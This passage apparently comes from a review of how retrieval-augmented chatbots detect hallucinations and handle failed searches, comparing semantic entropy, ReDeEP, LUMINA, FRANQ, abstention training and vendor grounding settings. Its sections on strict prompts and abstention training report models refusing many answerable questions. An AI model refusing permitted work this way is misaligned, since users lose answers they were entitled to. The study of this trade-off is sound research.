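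The ranking of the repairs is more reliable than the percentages because, even before any repair, the Qwen judge rated only 25.6% of the 176 clean responses as clean, and the Gemma judge only 2.3%. The system also edited 83.5% of those clean responses. Nobody measured whether users would find the repaired versions more useful, and some were clearly worse. In one restaurant description, the system replaced a claim about the ambiance with a sentence about the menu.

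Repairing an answer is less useful after a failed search. If the whole answer came from memory, deleting the unsupported claims leaves nothing, and replacing them could insert text from a passage that is related to the question but doesn't answer it.

### Comparing several answers

A model that doesn't know a fact may give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a way to measure this variation:

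1. The system samples ten answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. It groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning.
3. It calculates the entropy of the groups, which is a measure of how evenly the answers spread across them:

**H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ**

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. This version needs only the text of the answers. The standard version also uses the model's probability for each answer, but the two performed similarly.

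Suppose a model answers the copper horse armor question ten times. Five answers give 8 points, three give 7 and two give 5. The entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. The entropy would be 0 nats if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed. The designer chooses a threshold above which the system treats the answer as unreliable.

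If the model gave 8 points all ten times, the entropy would be 0 even though the answer is wrong. It would also be 0 if the model denied the question's premise every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and not mistakes that a model has learned from its training data.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers, scored 0.691. Semantic entropy relies on grouping answers by meaning, which can still go wrong. In one case, answers of "1998" were separated from answers of "1 October 1998", so a correct answer looked uncertain.

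For a long answer, the system breaks the text into claims. For each claim, it writes questions that the claim would answer, samples three new answers to each question, and compares them with the claim. This avoids mistaking a change of subject for a disagreement, but it requires many more model calls.

These tests used models from 2024 and earlier, and the questions in the main comparison came without documents. The results therefore show how well the method detects unreliable memory, but not whether retrieved passages affect it.

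### Measuring the use of passages and memory

Two methods examine the model's internal state for signs that it relied on memory instead of the passages. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) is based on the different roles of attention heads, which can copy from the passages, and feed-forward layers, which can add stored information.

ReDeEP measures how much each token of the answer draws on the passages. It finds the 10% of passage tokens that an attention head weights most heavily for that answer token, and averages their vectors from the model's last layer. The context score is the cosine between this average and the answer token's own vector, the same measure retrievers use to compare a question with a chunk. A low score means the token has little in common with the text the head attended to.

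To measure the use of memory, ReDeEP converts the model's internal state into a provisional set of probabilities for the next token, just before and just after the feed-forward part of a layer:

**memory score = JSD(before, after)**

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. A high score means that the feed-forward part changed the prediction a lot. The method then combines the two measurements:

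**hallucination score = Σ α × memory score − Σ β × context score**

The sums run over selected layers and heads, and α and β are positive weights fitted to the data. The method averages the result over all tokens in the answer. A second version compares chunks of text instead of single tokens.

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores for supported responses than for hallucinated ones. Disturbing the selected heads and feed-forward parts affected the model's predictions more than disturbing others did, which is evidence that the selected parts matter. However, earlier experiments found that the same head can switch roles.

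A designer has to select the heads and layers again for each new model. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, tried to avoid this. Their method runs the same answer through the model with the retrieved documents and again with random ones. If the model's probabilities for the next token hardly change, the answer did not depend much on the documents. LUMINA measures the change with a distance called maximum mean discrepancy:

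**context use = E[k(A, A′)] + E[k(B, B′)] − 2E[k(A, B)]**

A and A′ are tokens drawn from the model's probabilities when it has the retrieved documents, B and B′ are tokens drawn when it has random ones, and E is an average. The function k gives the similarity between two tokens on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the retrieved documents make the model certain that the next token is "four", the random ones make it certain of "eight", and the similarity between these words is 0.8. The distance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8, or 0.4. If both sets of documents made the model certain of "eight", the distance would be 0.

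For memory, LUMINA measures how late in the network the model settles on its next token:

**memory use = Σ l × (1 − min(pₗ / p, 1)) / Σ (l / Hₗ)**

The sums run over every layer l except the last. The most likely token in the final prediction has probability p, and the same token has probability pₗ at layer l. If pₗ is already p or more at an early layer, that layer adds nothing to the numerator. Later layers count for more. Hₗ is the entropy of layer l's prediction, so the denominator adjusts for how uncertain the layers are. The researchers interpret late changes as information that the model adds from memory.

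The final score is half the memory use minus half the context use, averaged over the answer. The table shows the AUROC that Yeh and colleagues measured for both methods and for a simpler uncertainty measure based on token probabilities and adjusted for the answer's length. HalluRAG is a second dataset of RAG answers to questions.

| Dataset | Model | ReDeEP | LUMINA | Simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
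| RAGTruth | Llama 2 7B | 0.727 | 0.765 | 0.696 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 2 13B | 0.806 | 0.857 | 0.768 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 3 8B | 0.750 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| RAGTruth | Mistral 7B | 0.762 | 0.769 | 0.761 |
| HalluRAG | Llama 2 7B | 0.677 | 0.915 | 0.910 |
| HalluRAG | Llama 2 13B | 0.765 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| HalluRAG | Mistral 7B | 0.787 | 0.990 | 0.919 |

LUMINA usually did best, but in two of the seven rows its lead over the simpler measure was less than 0.01. ReDeEP's own results on RAGTruth were similar to those here, at 0.73 to 0.82 for the three Llama models. Its published comparison with other methods is less reliable, because four of those methods have the same figures for both Llama 2 models, which looks like a copying error.

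Neither method was designed for a failed search. ReDeEP covers only cases where the retrieved text is accurate and relevant, and LUMINA assumes that it is also sufficient. Yeh and colleagues relaxed this assumption by randomly removing up to 30% of the sentences in the retrieved text. Results were stable for three models but fell noticeably for Llama 2 13B. Many questions would still be answerable after such a cut, so the test doesn't show how well LUMINA works when the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer.

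An answer recalled entirely from memory should get a low score for context use, which would help LUMINA flag it. But a proper refusal might get a low score too, because the model would also refuse if it were given random documents. Nobody has tested LUMINA on refusals after a failed search.

Both methods need access to a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release for their leading models. In tests on responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Yeh and colleagues found that an open model could substitute for the one that wrote the answer. The scores then describe how the open model processes the text, so they are only indirect evidence of what the original model had in memory.

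In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace each part of an answer back to the text that most influenced it. In their examples, hallucinated parts depended more on what the model had already written and less on the retrieved passages. They then use a small classifier to classify each part as hallucinated or not, based on the part itself and the text that influenced it.

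### Combining support and uncertainty

An organisation that accepts true answers from memory needs to find the false claims among the unsupported ones. Fadeeva and colleagues designed a method called FRANQ for this purpose. It estimates the probability that a claim is true as

**P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)**

For long answers, it fills in the formula as follows:

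- AlignScore estimates the probability that the passages support the claim.
- If they do, the probability that the model gave to the claim's words, with the passages in the prompt, indicates whether the claim is true.
- If they don't, the method removes the passages and calculates the probability of the same words again. This measures how strongly the model's memory favours the claim.

The raw probabilities are poor estimates of how likely a claim is to be true, so the researchers adjust them using claims that people have already checked, with separate adjustments for supported and unsupported claims.

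Suppose a chatbot says copper horse armor has 8 points, and AlignScore gives that claim a 5% chance of being supported. If the claim is supported, it has a 90% chance of being true. If it isn't, and comes only from the model's memory, it has a 30% chance. The overall estimate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3, or 33%. Another claim with the same 5% chance of being supported, but an 85% chance of being true from memory, would score about 85%, so the system could keep it.

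For unsupported claims in long answers, the memory estimate separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.667, which is better than AlignScore's 0.477 but still weak. Across all claims by the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, FRANQ's average precision in finding false ones was 0.140, compared with about 0.06 for a random ranking. Most of the claims it ranked as suspicious would therefore still be true.

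Short answers gave better results. For these, FRANQ samples several answers and scores unsupported ones by the sum of eigenvalues, which is roughly the number of different meanings among the samples. Across four sets of questions, this score separated true from false unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.807. This is the most direct evidence here that a system can detect false answers from memory, though it comes from one small model and leaves out refusals.

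The full method does little better than its best parts alone. On short answers from the same model, FRANQ's average precision in finding false answers was 0.631, while another measure of variation among the samples scored 0.629 by itself. When the researchers replaced half of the passages with unrelated ones, the scores were 0.695 and 0.687. This test is closer to a failed search than removing a few sentences is, but the remaining passages could still contain the answer.

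### How passages affect uncertainty

Retrieved passages can make a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested this in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* by asking two models PopQA questions with no document, with an irrelevant document and with one containing the answer. The table shows average uncertainty. The paper's semantic entropy values are on a different scale from the example above.

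| Model | Measure | No document | Irrelevant document | Relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Semantic entropy | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.19 |
| Llama 2 7B | Sum of eigenvalues | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Mistral 7B | Semantic entropy | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.26 |
| Mistral 7B | Sum of eigenvalues | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Mistral's ten sampled answers had, on average, almost the same meaning as one another, whether the model was given a relevant or an irrelevant document. A system that accepted answers because they were consistent would have accepted them in both cases.

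Some of this fall in semantic entropy may be harmless, because ten identical refusals would also lower it. Semantic entropy rose slightly when Llama 2 kept the same answer despite the irrelevant document, so the overall fall must come from questions where the document changed the answer. The averages don't show whether the new answer was a refusal or a new mistake.

The researchers also set out five conditions that a good measure of uncertainty should meet when a system adds passages. Suppose a user asks for the name of Manchester United's stadium, which is Old Trafford.

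| What happens when the system adds passages | Uncertainty should | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer stays "Old Trafford", and the passages support it | Fall | Fell |
| The answer stays "Wembley", and the passages contradict it | Rise | Mostly fell |
| The answer changes from "Wembley" to "Old Trafford" | Fall | Fell |
| The answer changes from "Old Trafford" to "Wembley" | Rise | Mostly fell |
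| The answer stays the same, and the passages are unrelated | Stay about the same | Varied by model and dataset |

None of the measures they tested met all five. To improve them, Soudani and colleagues multiplied each uncertainty score by a number that depends on a groundedness check:

**1.20 − 0.05 × same answer − 0.05 × support for old answer − 0.90 × support for new answer**

The old answer is the one the model gave without passages, and each term runs from 0 to 1. If the passages fully support an answer that hasn't changed, the system multiplies its uncertainty by 0.20. If they don't support the new answer at all, the multiplier is between 1.10 and 1.20. This adjustment raised semantic entropy's AUROC for Llama 2 from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA and from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions.

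The correction mainly separates supported answers from unsupported ones. After a failed search, nearly every answer from memory would get about the same multiplier, so the correction would do little to distinguish true answers from false ones.

These results look worse than FRANQ's. On the same three datasets, the uncorrected sum of eigenvalues had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.70 for Llama 2 and 0.74 to 0.82 for Fadeeva and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter Llama model. But the groups used different models and graded answers differently, and Fadeeva and colleagues left out refusals. The choice of model clearly matters, because in their tests the same measure scored 0.75 on Natural Questions with the Llama model but 0.65 with Falcon 3B.

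### Detectors that work for one model but not another

Shen tested whether answers that resemble their passages are better supported. The method links each sentence of an answer to passages with similar enough embeddings, then scores the answer by how well its sentences connect to the evidence. Supported answers scored slightly higher on average than hallucinated ones for all three Llama 2 models, but hallucinated answers scored higher for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B.

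In one case, GPT-4's partly unsupported answer about cleaning under a laptop keyboard received the top score because its wording closely followed the passages. An answer from memory could pass the same test if it were written in the style of a near-miss passage.

The evidence for a reversal is weak. If GPT-4 hallucinated at its overall rate, only about six of its 146 test answers would be hallucinations, and the differences in average score were small for every model. Overall, the method did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.556. It is safer to conclude that similarity is a poor measure of support, whichever model wrote the answer.

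The result also depends on which model does the checking. Mulakkayala and colleagues gave their three judge models the same instructions, but the models often flagged different responses as containing unsupported content. A company would therefore need to test a detector with its own generator as well as its own documents.

### What each method needs and detects

The right choice of method depends partly on whether a company accepts correct answers from memory.

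| Method | What it reads | Main cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness check | The answer and the passages | A model call for each claim | Lack of support |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers to the same question | About ten extra answers, plus comparisons between them | Falsehood, if the errors vary |
| ReDeEP | The model's internal state | Access to weights, and selecting heads and layers for each model | Lack of support, tested with relevant passages |
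| LUMINA | The model's internal state with retrieved and random documents | Access to weights, and a second run with random documents | Lack of support, tested mostly with sufficient passages |
| FRANQ | The passages, and token probabilities or sampled answers | About 1.7 seconds on top of a 2.2-second answer in one test, plus a few hundred labelled examples | Falsehood, with or without support |
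| Uncertainty corrected for support | Sampled answers, the passages and an answer written without them | Ten samples, another answer and a groundedness check | Falsehood, mainly by separating supported answers from unsupported ones |

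## What should a system do when its search finds nothing?

When the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, a system can decline to answer, answer from memory, give a less specific answer, search again or ask the user for more detail. The best choice depends mainly on how likely the model's memory is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### The case for answering only from the documents

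Under strict grounding, a system answers only when the retrieved passages support the answer. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's chatbot for the maximum dose of a drug and expects the figure from the hospital's own protocol. If the search misses the protocol and the model supplies a dose it learned in training, the answer may be right for most hospitals but wrong for this one. It looks the same as an answer from the protocol, so the nurse could catch the error only by checking every reply against the documents.

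Strict grounding also helps the people who maintain the documents see what is missing. If the chatbot keeps declining a common question, someone should probably write a page about it. A fluent answer from memory would hide that gap. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, also argues that limiting answers from its workplace chatbot, Amazon Q Business, to a company's own data can avoid incorrect statements. This can prevent errors from memory, but the model can still misread a document or repeat a mistake in one.

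The disadvantage is that users lose good answers. When Thakur and colleagues prompted models to use only the provided context, the models declined to answer 33% to 78% of the answerable Minecraft questions, compared with 5% to 19% when they could also use their own knowledge.

### The case for answering from memory

When Joren and colleagues' automatic rater labeled the context insufficient, leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. A system that refused all these questions would lose those correct answers. Many of the correct answers remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer with no passages, so incomplete passages must have helped too.

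The table shows other causes besides knowledge from training, which the researchers consider the main one. They did not report how common each was.

| Why the answer could be right | Example |
|---|---|
| Few possible answers | Which of two bands, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie, has more members? |
| Part of the answer is in the passages | The passages describe *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* as a video game and name Walt Disney as a voice of Mickey Mouse, so the model has to infer that the game is about Mickey Mouse |
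| The question is ambiguous | Who is the spouse of a cast member from *King of the Mountain*? The model happens to pick the intended cast member |
| The rater made a mistake | The passages were sufficient after all, or the answer was wrong and the rater accepted it |

None of these is good evidence that the model has a reliable memory of the fact. The success rate also depends heavily on the questions. The researchers chose their 115 hand-labelled examples to be difficult and drew some of them from tests of rare subjects. On the examples with insufficient context, five models answered only 8% to 23% correctly.

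When GPT-4o did answer those questions, it was right about 60% of the time, compared with 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. By the k/(k + 1) rule, GPT-4o's answers were worth giving if a wrong answer did less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one did good. For Gemini, that limit was just under a quarter.

A model's memory is much more reliable for common knowledge. LiveChatAI, a chatbot vendor, gives the example of a customer who asks "What is an SSL certificate?" when the company's documents don't explain it. Most models can answer that correctly, so refusing would not help the customer. But the same model has no source for the company's refund terms. A sensible policy would therefore allow answers from memory for stable, widely documented facts and forbid them for private, recent or obscure ones, although the system would then have to determine which kind of fact a question requires.

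### Strict and permissive prompts compared

In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) compared the two policies using three older models. They split each question into smaller ones, retrieved five chunks of text for each, and had the model combine its partial answers. The strict prompt told the model to use only the chunks and to return "NO_ANSWER" if they did not support an answer. The permissive prompt supplied the same chunks but also let the model use its memory.

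The table shows average F1, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

| Questions | Model | Strict | Permissive | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, complex reasoning | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.176 | 0.357 | 0.340 |
| Medical, complex reasoning | GPT-4o mini | 0.089 | 0.161 | 0.127 |
| Medical, complex reasoning | Llama 3 8B | 0.226 | 0.306 | 0.306 |
| HotpotQA, hard | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.473 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
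| HotpotQA, hard | GPT-4o mini | 0.411 | 0.609 | 0.427 |
| HotpotQA, hard | Llama 3 8B | 0.149 | 0.296 | 0.195 |

The permissive prompt always scored higher than the strict one, but the scoring favours it because "NO_ANSWER" scores zero, the same as a false answer. One question asked for the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier, who was a Serb. GPT-4o mini declined to answer under the strict prompt and answered "Bosnian" under the permissive one, and both responses scored zero. With no passages, it answered correctly.

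F1 also penalises long answers. When the answer was the American football player Billy Vessels, his name alone scored 1.00, while two correct sentences about him scored 0.16. These averages therefore can't show which policy gives fewer false answers. The researchers report that about 30% of questions scored worse under the permissive prompt, though their summary gives the same percentage for a different comparison.

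Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models often override good evidence with their own knowledge. They classify 28.4% of questions from the smaller medical set and 42.3% of those from HotpotQA this way. But in their example about Vessels, the retrieved passages were similar to the questions and gave little or no support for the answers. That looks more like a failed search, after which the model answered from memory. The category therefore probably includes many cases where the search found passages that were related to the question but didn't support an answer.

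### Training a model to decline

Developers can train a model to abstain more often, but it may then decline questions it could have answered. Thakur and colleagues tested three small models with this kind of training on their Minecraft questions, using a single search. Trust-Align trains models to prefer answers that the documents support and to abstain otherwise. Abstain-R1 learned through reinforcement learning to reply "I don't know" and state what information is missing.

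| Model | Correct abstention, before and after training | Accuracy on answerable questions, before and after | Answerable questions attempted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% → 89.3% | 49.1% → 22.7% | 43.6% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% → 89.7% | 57.9% → 24.5% | 42.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 35.7% → 87.7% | 49.1% → 44.9% | 73.1% |

Trust-Align 3B declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. The model it was trained from had scored 43.2% on those same questions, so the training replaced many correct answers with refusals. On the questions it still attempted, its accuracy was 52.2%, about the same as the original model's 50.3%.

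Much of Abstain-R1's improvement came from its prompt. When the researchers gave the same prompt to the original model, its correct abstention rate rose from 35.7% to 75.7% without any training, and it attempted 75.9% of the answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off matched Abstain-R1's abstention rate and attempted more answerable questions (78.7%). Gemma 4 31B balanced abstaining and answering better than any of the three specially trained models.

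The test was somewhat unfair to these models. Trust-Align is trained to decline whenever the documents don't state the answer, while the Minecraft test also accepts answers from memory. Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved passages.

An earlier attempt by Joren and colleagues had worse results. They trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with passages, replacing the answers to 400 of them with "I don't know". In one version, they chose the 400 from questions with insufficient context. The trained model abstained on 2.2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8% before training, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The results on HotpotQA were similar.

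The mix of examples may explain this. Only about 44% of the HotpotQA questions they drew from had sufficient context, so roughly 1,100 of the 2,000 examples probably lacked it. If so, the training still rewarded an answer for about 700 of those. Shi and colleagues did restore refusals in small models, using reinforcement learning that rewarded declining on every problem they had made unanswerable.

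### Answering when the odds are good enough

Selective answering leaves the generator unchanged and adds a step that decides whether to show the generator's answer. Joren and colleagues base this decision on whether the context is sufficient and how confident the model is. They judge sufficiency by the yes-or-no label from FLAMe, the cheaper of their raters.

To measure an open model's confidence, they sample 20 answers and have the model judge five times whether an answer is correct. That would cost too much with commercial models, so they ask those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.

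A logistic regression then combines the two signals. The researchers use it to predict hallucinations, which is equivalent to estimating the chance that an answer is right:

**P(right) = σ(b + w₁ × confidence + w₂ × sufficient)**

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The constant b and the weights w₁ and w₂ come from past questions with known answers. Suppose b is −3, w₁ is 4 and w₂ is 1.5. If the model is 90% confident and the context is insufficient, the sum is −3 + 3.6 + 0 = 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 65%. The table applies the formula to 1,000 imaginary questions.

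| Context | Confidence | Chance of being right | Questions | Right if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 90% | 89% | 400 | 356 |
| Insufficient | 90% | 65% | 150 | 97 |
| Sufficient | 50% | 62% | 250 | 156 |
| Insufficient | 50% | 27% | 200 | 54 |

If the system answers every question, it gets 663 right and 337 wrong. With a threshold of 50%, it declines only the last group. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 80%, and 76% of its answers are right. With a threshold of 80%, which suits a product where a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, coverage falls to 40% and accuracy rises to 89%.

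A system that refused every question with insufficient context would answer 650 questions, 79% of them correctly. Compared with the 50% threshold, it would give 97 fewer right answers and 53 fewer wrong ones. That could be better for a medical chatbot but worse for a trivia app.

In Joren and colleagues' tests, adding the sufficiency label to confidence raised accuracy at the same coverage by more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, when the system answered only its safest questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5% at about 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, the label made no difference for Gemma, which answered only 18.4% of the questions correctly; the method can't do much for a model that is wrong so often. It also needs a set of questions with known answers, and these should resemble what users will ask.

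### Giving a less specific answer

Some passages lack the exact answer but support a broader one. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026), short for "category-level answering from deficient evidence", uses the question of which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The reference answer is familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited condition, but a retrieved passage may mention only hyperlipidemia, the wider family of diseases. Models given such a passage tend to guess a specific disease.

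Models answered multiple-choice questions that included the option "Not enough information to tell". The table shows how often three models chose it, depending on what the passage contained.

| Model | Exact disease | Only the family | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 55.3% | 83.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.5% | 18.1% | 45.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 43.3% | 75.0% |

When the passage named only the family, 45% to 59% of the models' answers were right, compared with 84% to 95% when it named the disease. The three columns cover different questions, so the researchers also edited the passages for 130 questions. Models abstained less often, by 17.4 percentage points, when the disease was replaced with its family than when the sentence was deleted. Because the question stayed the same, this is more direct evidence than the Minecraft test that a closer near-miss makes models guess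 more.

A confidence threshold would help little, because confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.72 when the passage named just the family. A 14-billion-parameter model was no more accurate on these passages than a 7-billion-parameter one. Telling models not to answer from a broad category made them decline more often on every kind of passage, including those that named the disease. The effect also appeared in questions about which species eat, pollinate or live on each other.

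A better reply would give the broader answer and admit the gap, for example, "Lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia, but I have no source for the specific type." Models sometimes give the broader answer without being told to. When Rayeed and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options, 17.5% to 45.0% of answers based on these passages named the disease family, and none named the exact disease. The researchers did not test a prompt that asks for the broader answer.

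They tested a more ambitious remedy, which looks up the disease family in an ontology, a database that groups diseases into categories. Given the right family, the database returned a list, typically of 14 diseases, that included the answer 98.5% of the time. Finding the right family was difficult because an article about a drug also names other conditions, such as side effects. When Qwen2.5 7B chose the family, the list included the answer only 30.0% of the time.

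Choosing from the list was also hard. Even with the right family, Qwen picked a correct disease 35.9% of the time, while picking the disease with the most research papers, regardless of the drug, worked 46.8% of the time. Across the whole process, the best version found a correct disease in 26.8% of cases. The researchers therefore suggest showing the whole list unless one candidate clearly leads. A pharmacist could use such a list, but a patient might find it confusing.

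### Searching again or asking the user

Searching again can help if the collection contains the answer and the first search missed it. In the Minecraft test, further searching hardly improved accuracy and made the system correctly decline to answer less often, but the first search had already found the right passage for 91.0% of the answerable questions. Further searching could improve accuracy more in a system with a weaker retriever.

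The damage also varied by model. Correct abstention fell from 56.3% to 24.7% for OLMo 3 32B, but only from 87.7% to 84.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off. A separate check after the last search of whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question might prevent some of this loss, because the decision would no longer depend on the model's assessment alone.

Asking the user for more detail helps when the question is unclear. Joren and colleagues give the example "What sport does Mia play?", where one passage describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and another describes a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They count this context as sufficient because it answers the question for either Mia. The question would therefore pass a sufficiency check, but the chatbot still needs to ask which Mia the user means or give both answers. Asking the Minecraft player for more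 detail about copper horse armor would not help, because no document in the collection covers it.

According to Microsoft, older chatbots that found no answer asked the user to rephrase and passed the conversation to a person if two attempts failed. Handing over to a person is still the best option for many private facts, such as why a supplier contract ended. Enjo's *AI Agent Answer Behavior* describes other options for when the search finds only a doubtful match. Enjo's customers can have the chatbot answer from the partial match, show a message the customer has written, or, in group channels, stay silent.

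### Labelling answers from memory

A label such as "This answer is from general knowledge, not your company's documents" would address the main objection to fallback, which is that users can't see it happen. But the system has to know when to show the label, which is difficult when one reply mixes retrieved passages with model memory. One solution is to try a strict prompt first. If the model declines, the system asks the question again without any passages and labels the new answer. This takes a second model call but doesn't rely on the model to report its own sources.

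Microsoft offers roughly the reverse in Copilot Studio, its tool for building chatbots. A builder can mark a trusted collection as an "official source", and answers based on it start with a notice. But the notice works only when a feature called generative orchestration is off, and the setting that permits general knowledge works only when that feature is on. A builder therefore can't use the notice to distinguish official answers from general knowledge in the same chatbot.

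A label doesn't make an answer more accurate, and it protects users only if they notice it and check the answer. A company would need to test whether its own users do this, particularly since people may stop reading a label that appears often.

### What companies can choose in current products

Many products let the company that sets up the chatbot choose between strict grounding and fallback. The table draws on Microsoft documentation, AWS's *Admin controls and guardrails in Amazon Q Business*, a Microsoft notice reposted by D365 Hub, and, for Amazon's default, Tutorialspoint's third-party guide *Amazon Q Business*.

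| Product | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Allow general knowledge | Apparently on |
| Microsoft Agent Builder | Discourage answers from the model's own knowledge | Off |
| Amazon Q Business | Allow fallback to the model's knowledge | Off |

Copilot Studio seems to let chatbots answer from model memory by default. This is an inference from Microsoft's *Generative Answers*, a training exercise in which builders switch this setting off and confirm the change in a window titled "Disabling the default AI knowledge". Elsewhere, Microsoft calls the setting "Allow ungrounded responses", which makes the risk clearer, and advises people to consider checking such answers against other sources. Microsoft's *Add knowledge to an agent* recommends turning the setting off if the chatbot should answer only from information the company has supplied.

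By default, Amazon Q Business replies "Sorry, I couldn't find enough information to answer" when a company's data lack the answer. In creator mode, which is meant for using the model directly, AWS says the system automatically falls back to the model's knowledge if the user's attached files don't contain the answer.

Smaller vendors describe the trade-off openly. LiveChatAI suggests that allowing general knowledge can reduce "I don't know" replies while a company is still building its document collection. The collection has the most gaps at that stage, so users would get the most answers from memory. CustomGPT.ai offers a similar option but warns in *Enable agent to use general LLM knowledge* that it significantly increases the chance of hallucination.

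Switching fallback off may not completely stop a chatbot from drawing on model memory. In a support article, Microsoft describes a Copilot Studio customer whose chatbot still seemed to mix learned knowledge into its answers after the customer disabled general knowledge. Microsoft acknowledges that the setting may not be working as intended. A company that needs strict grounding should test the finished chatbot with questions its documents can't answer.
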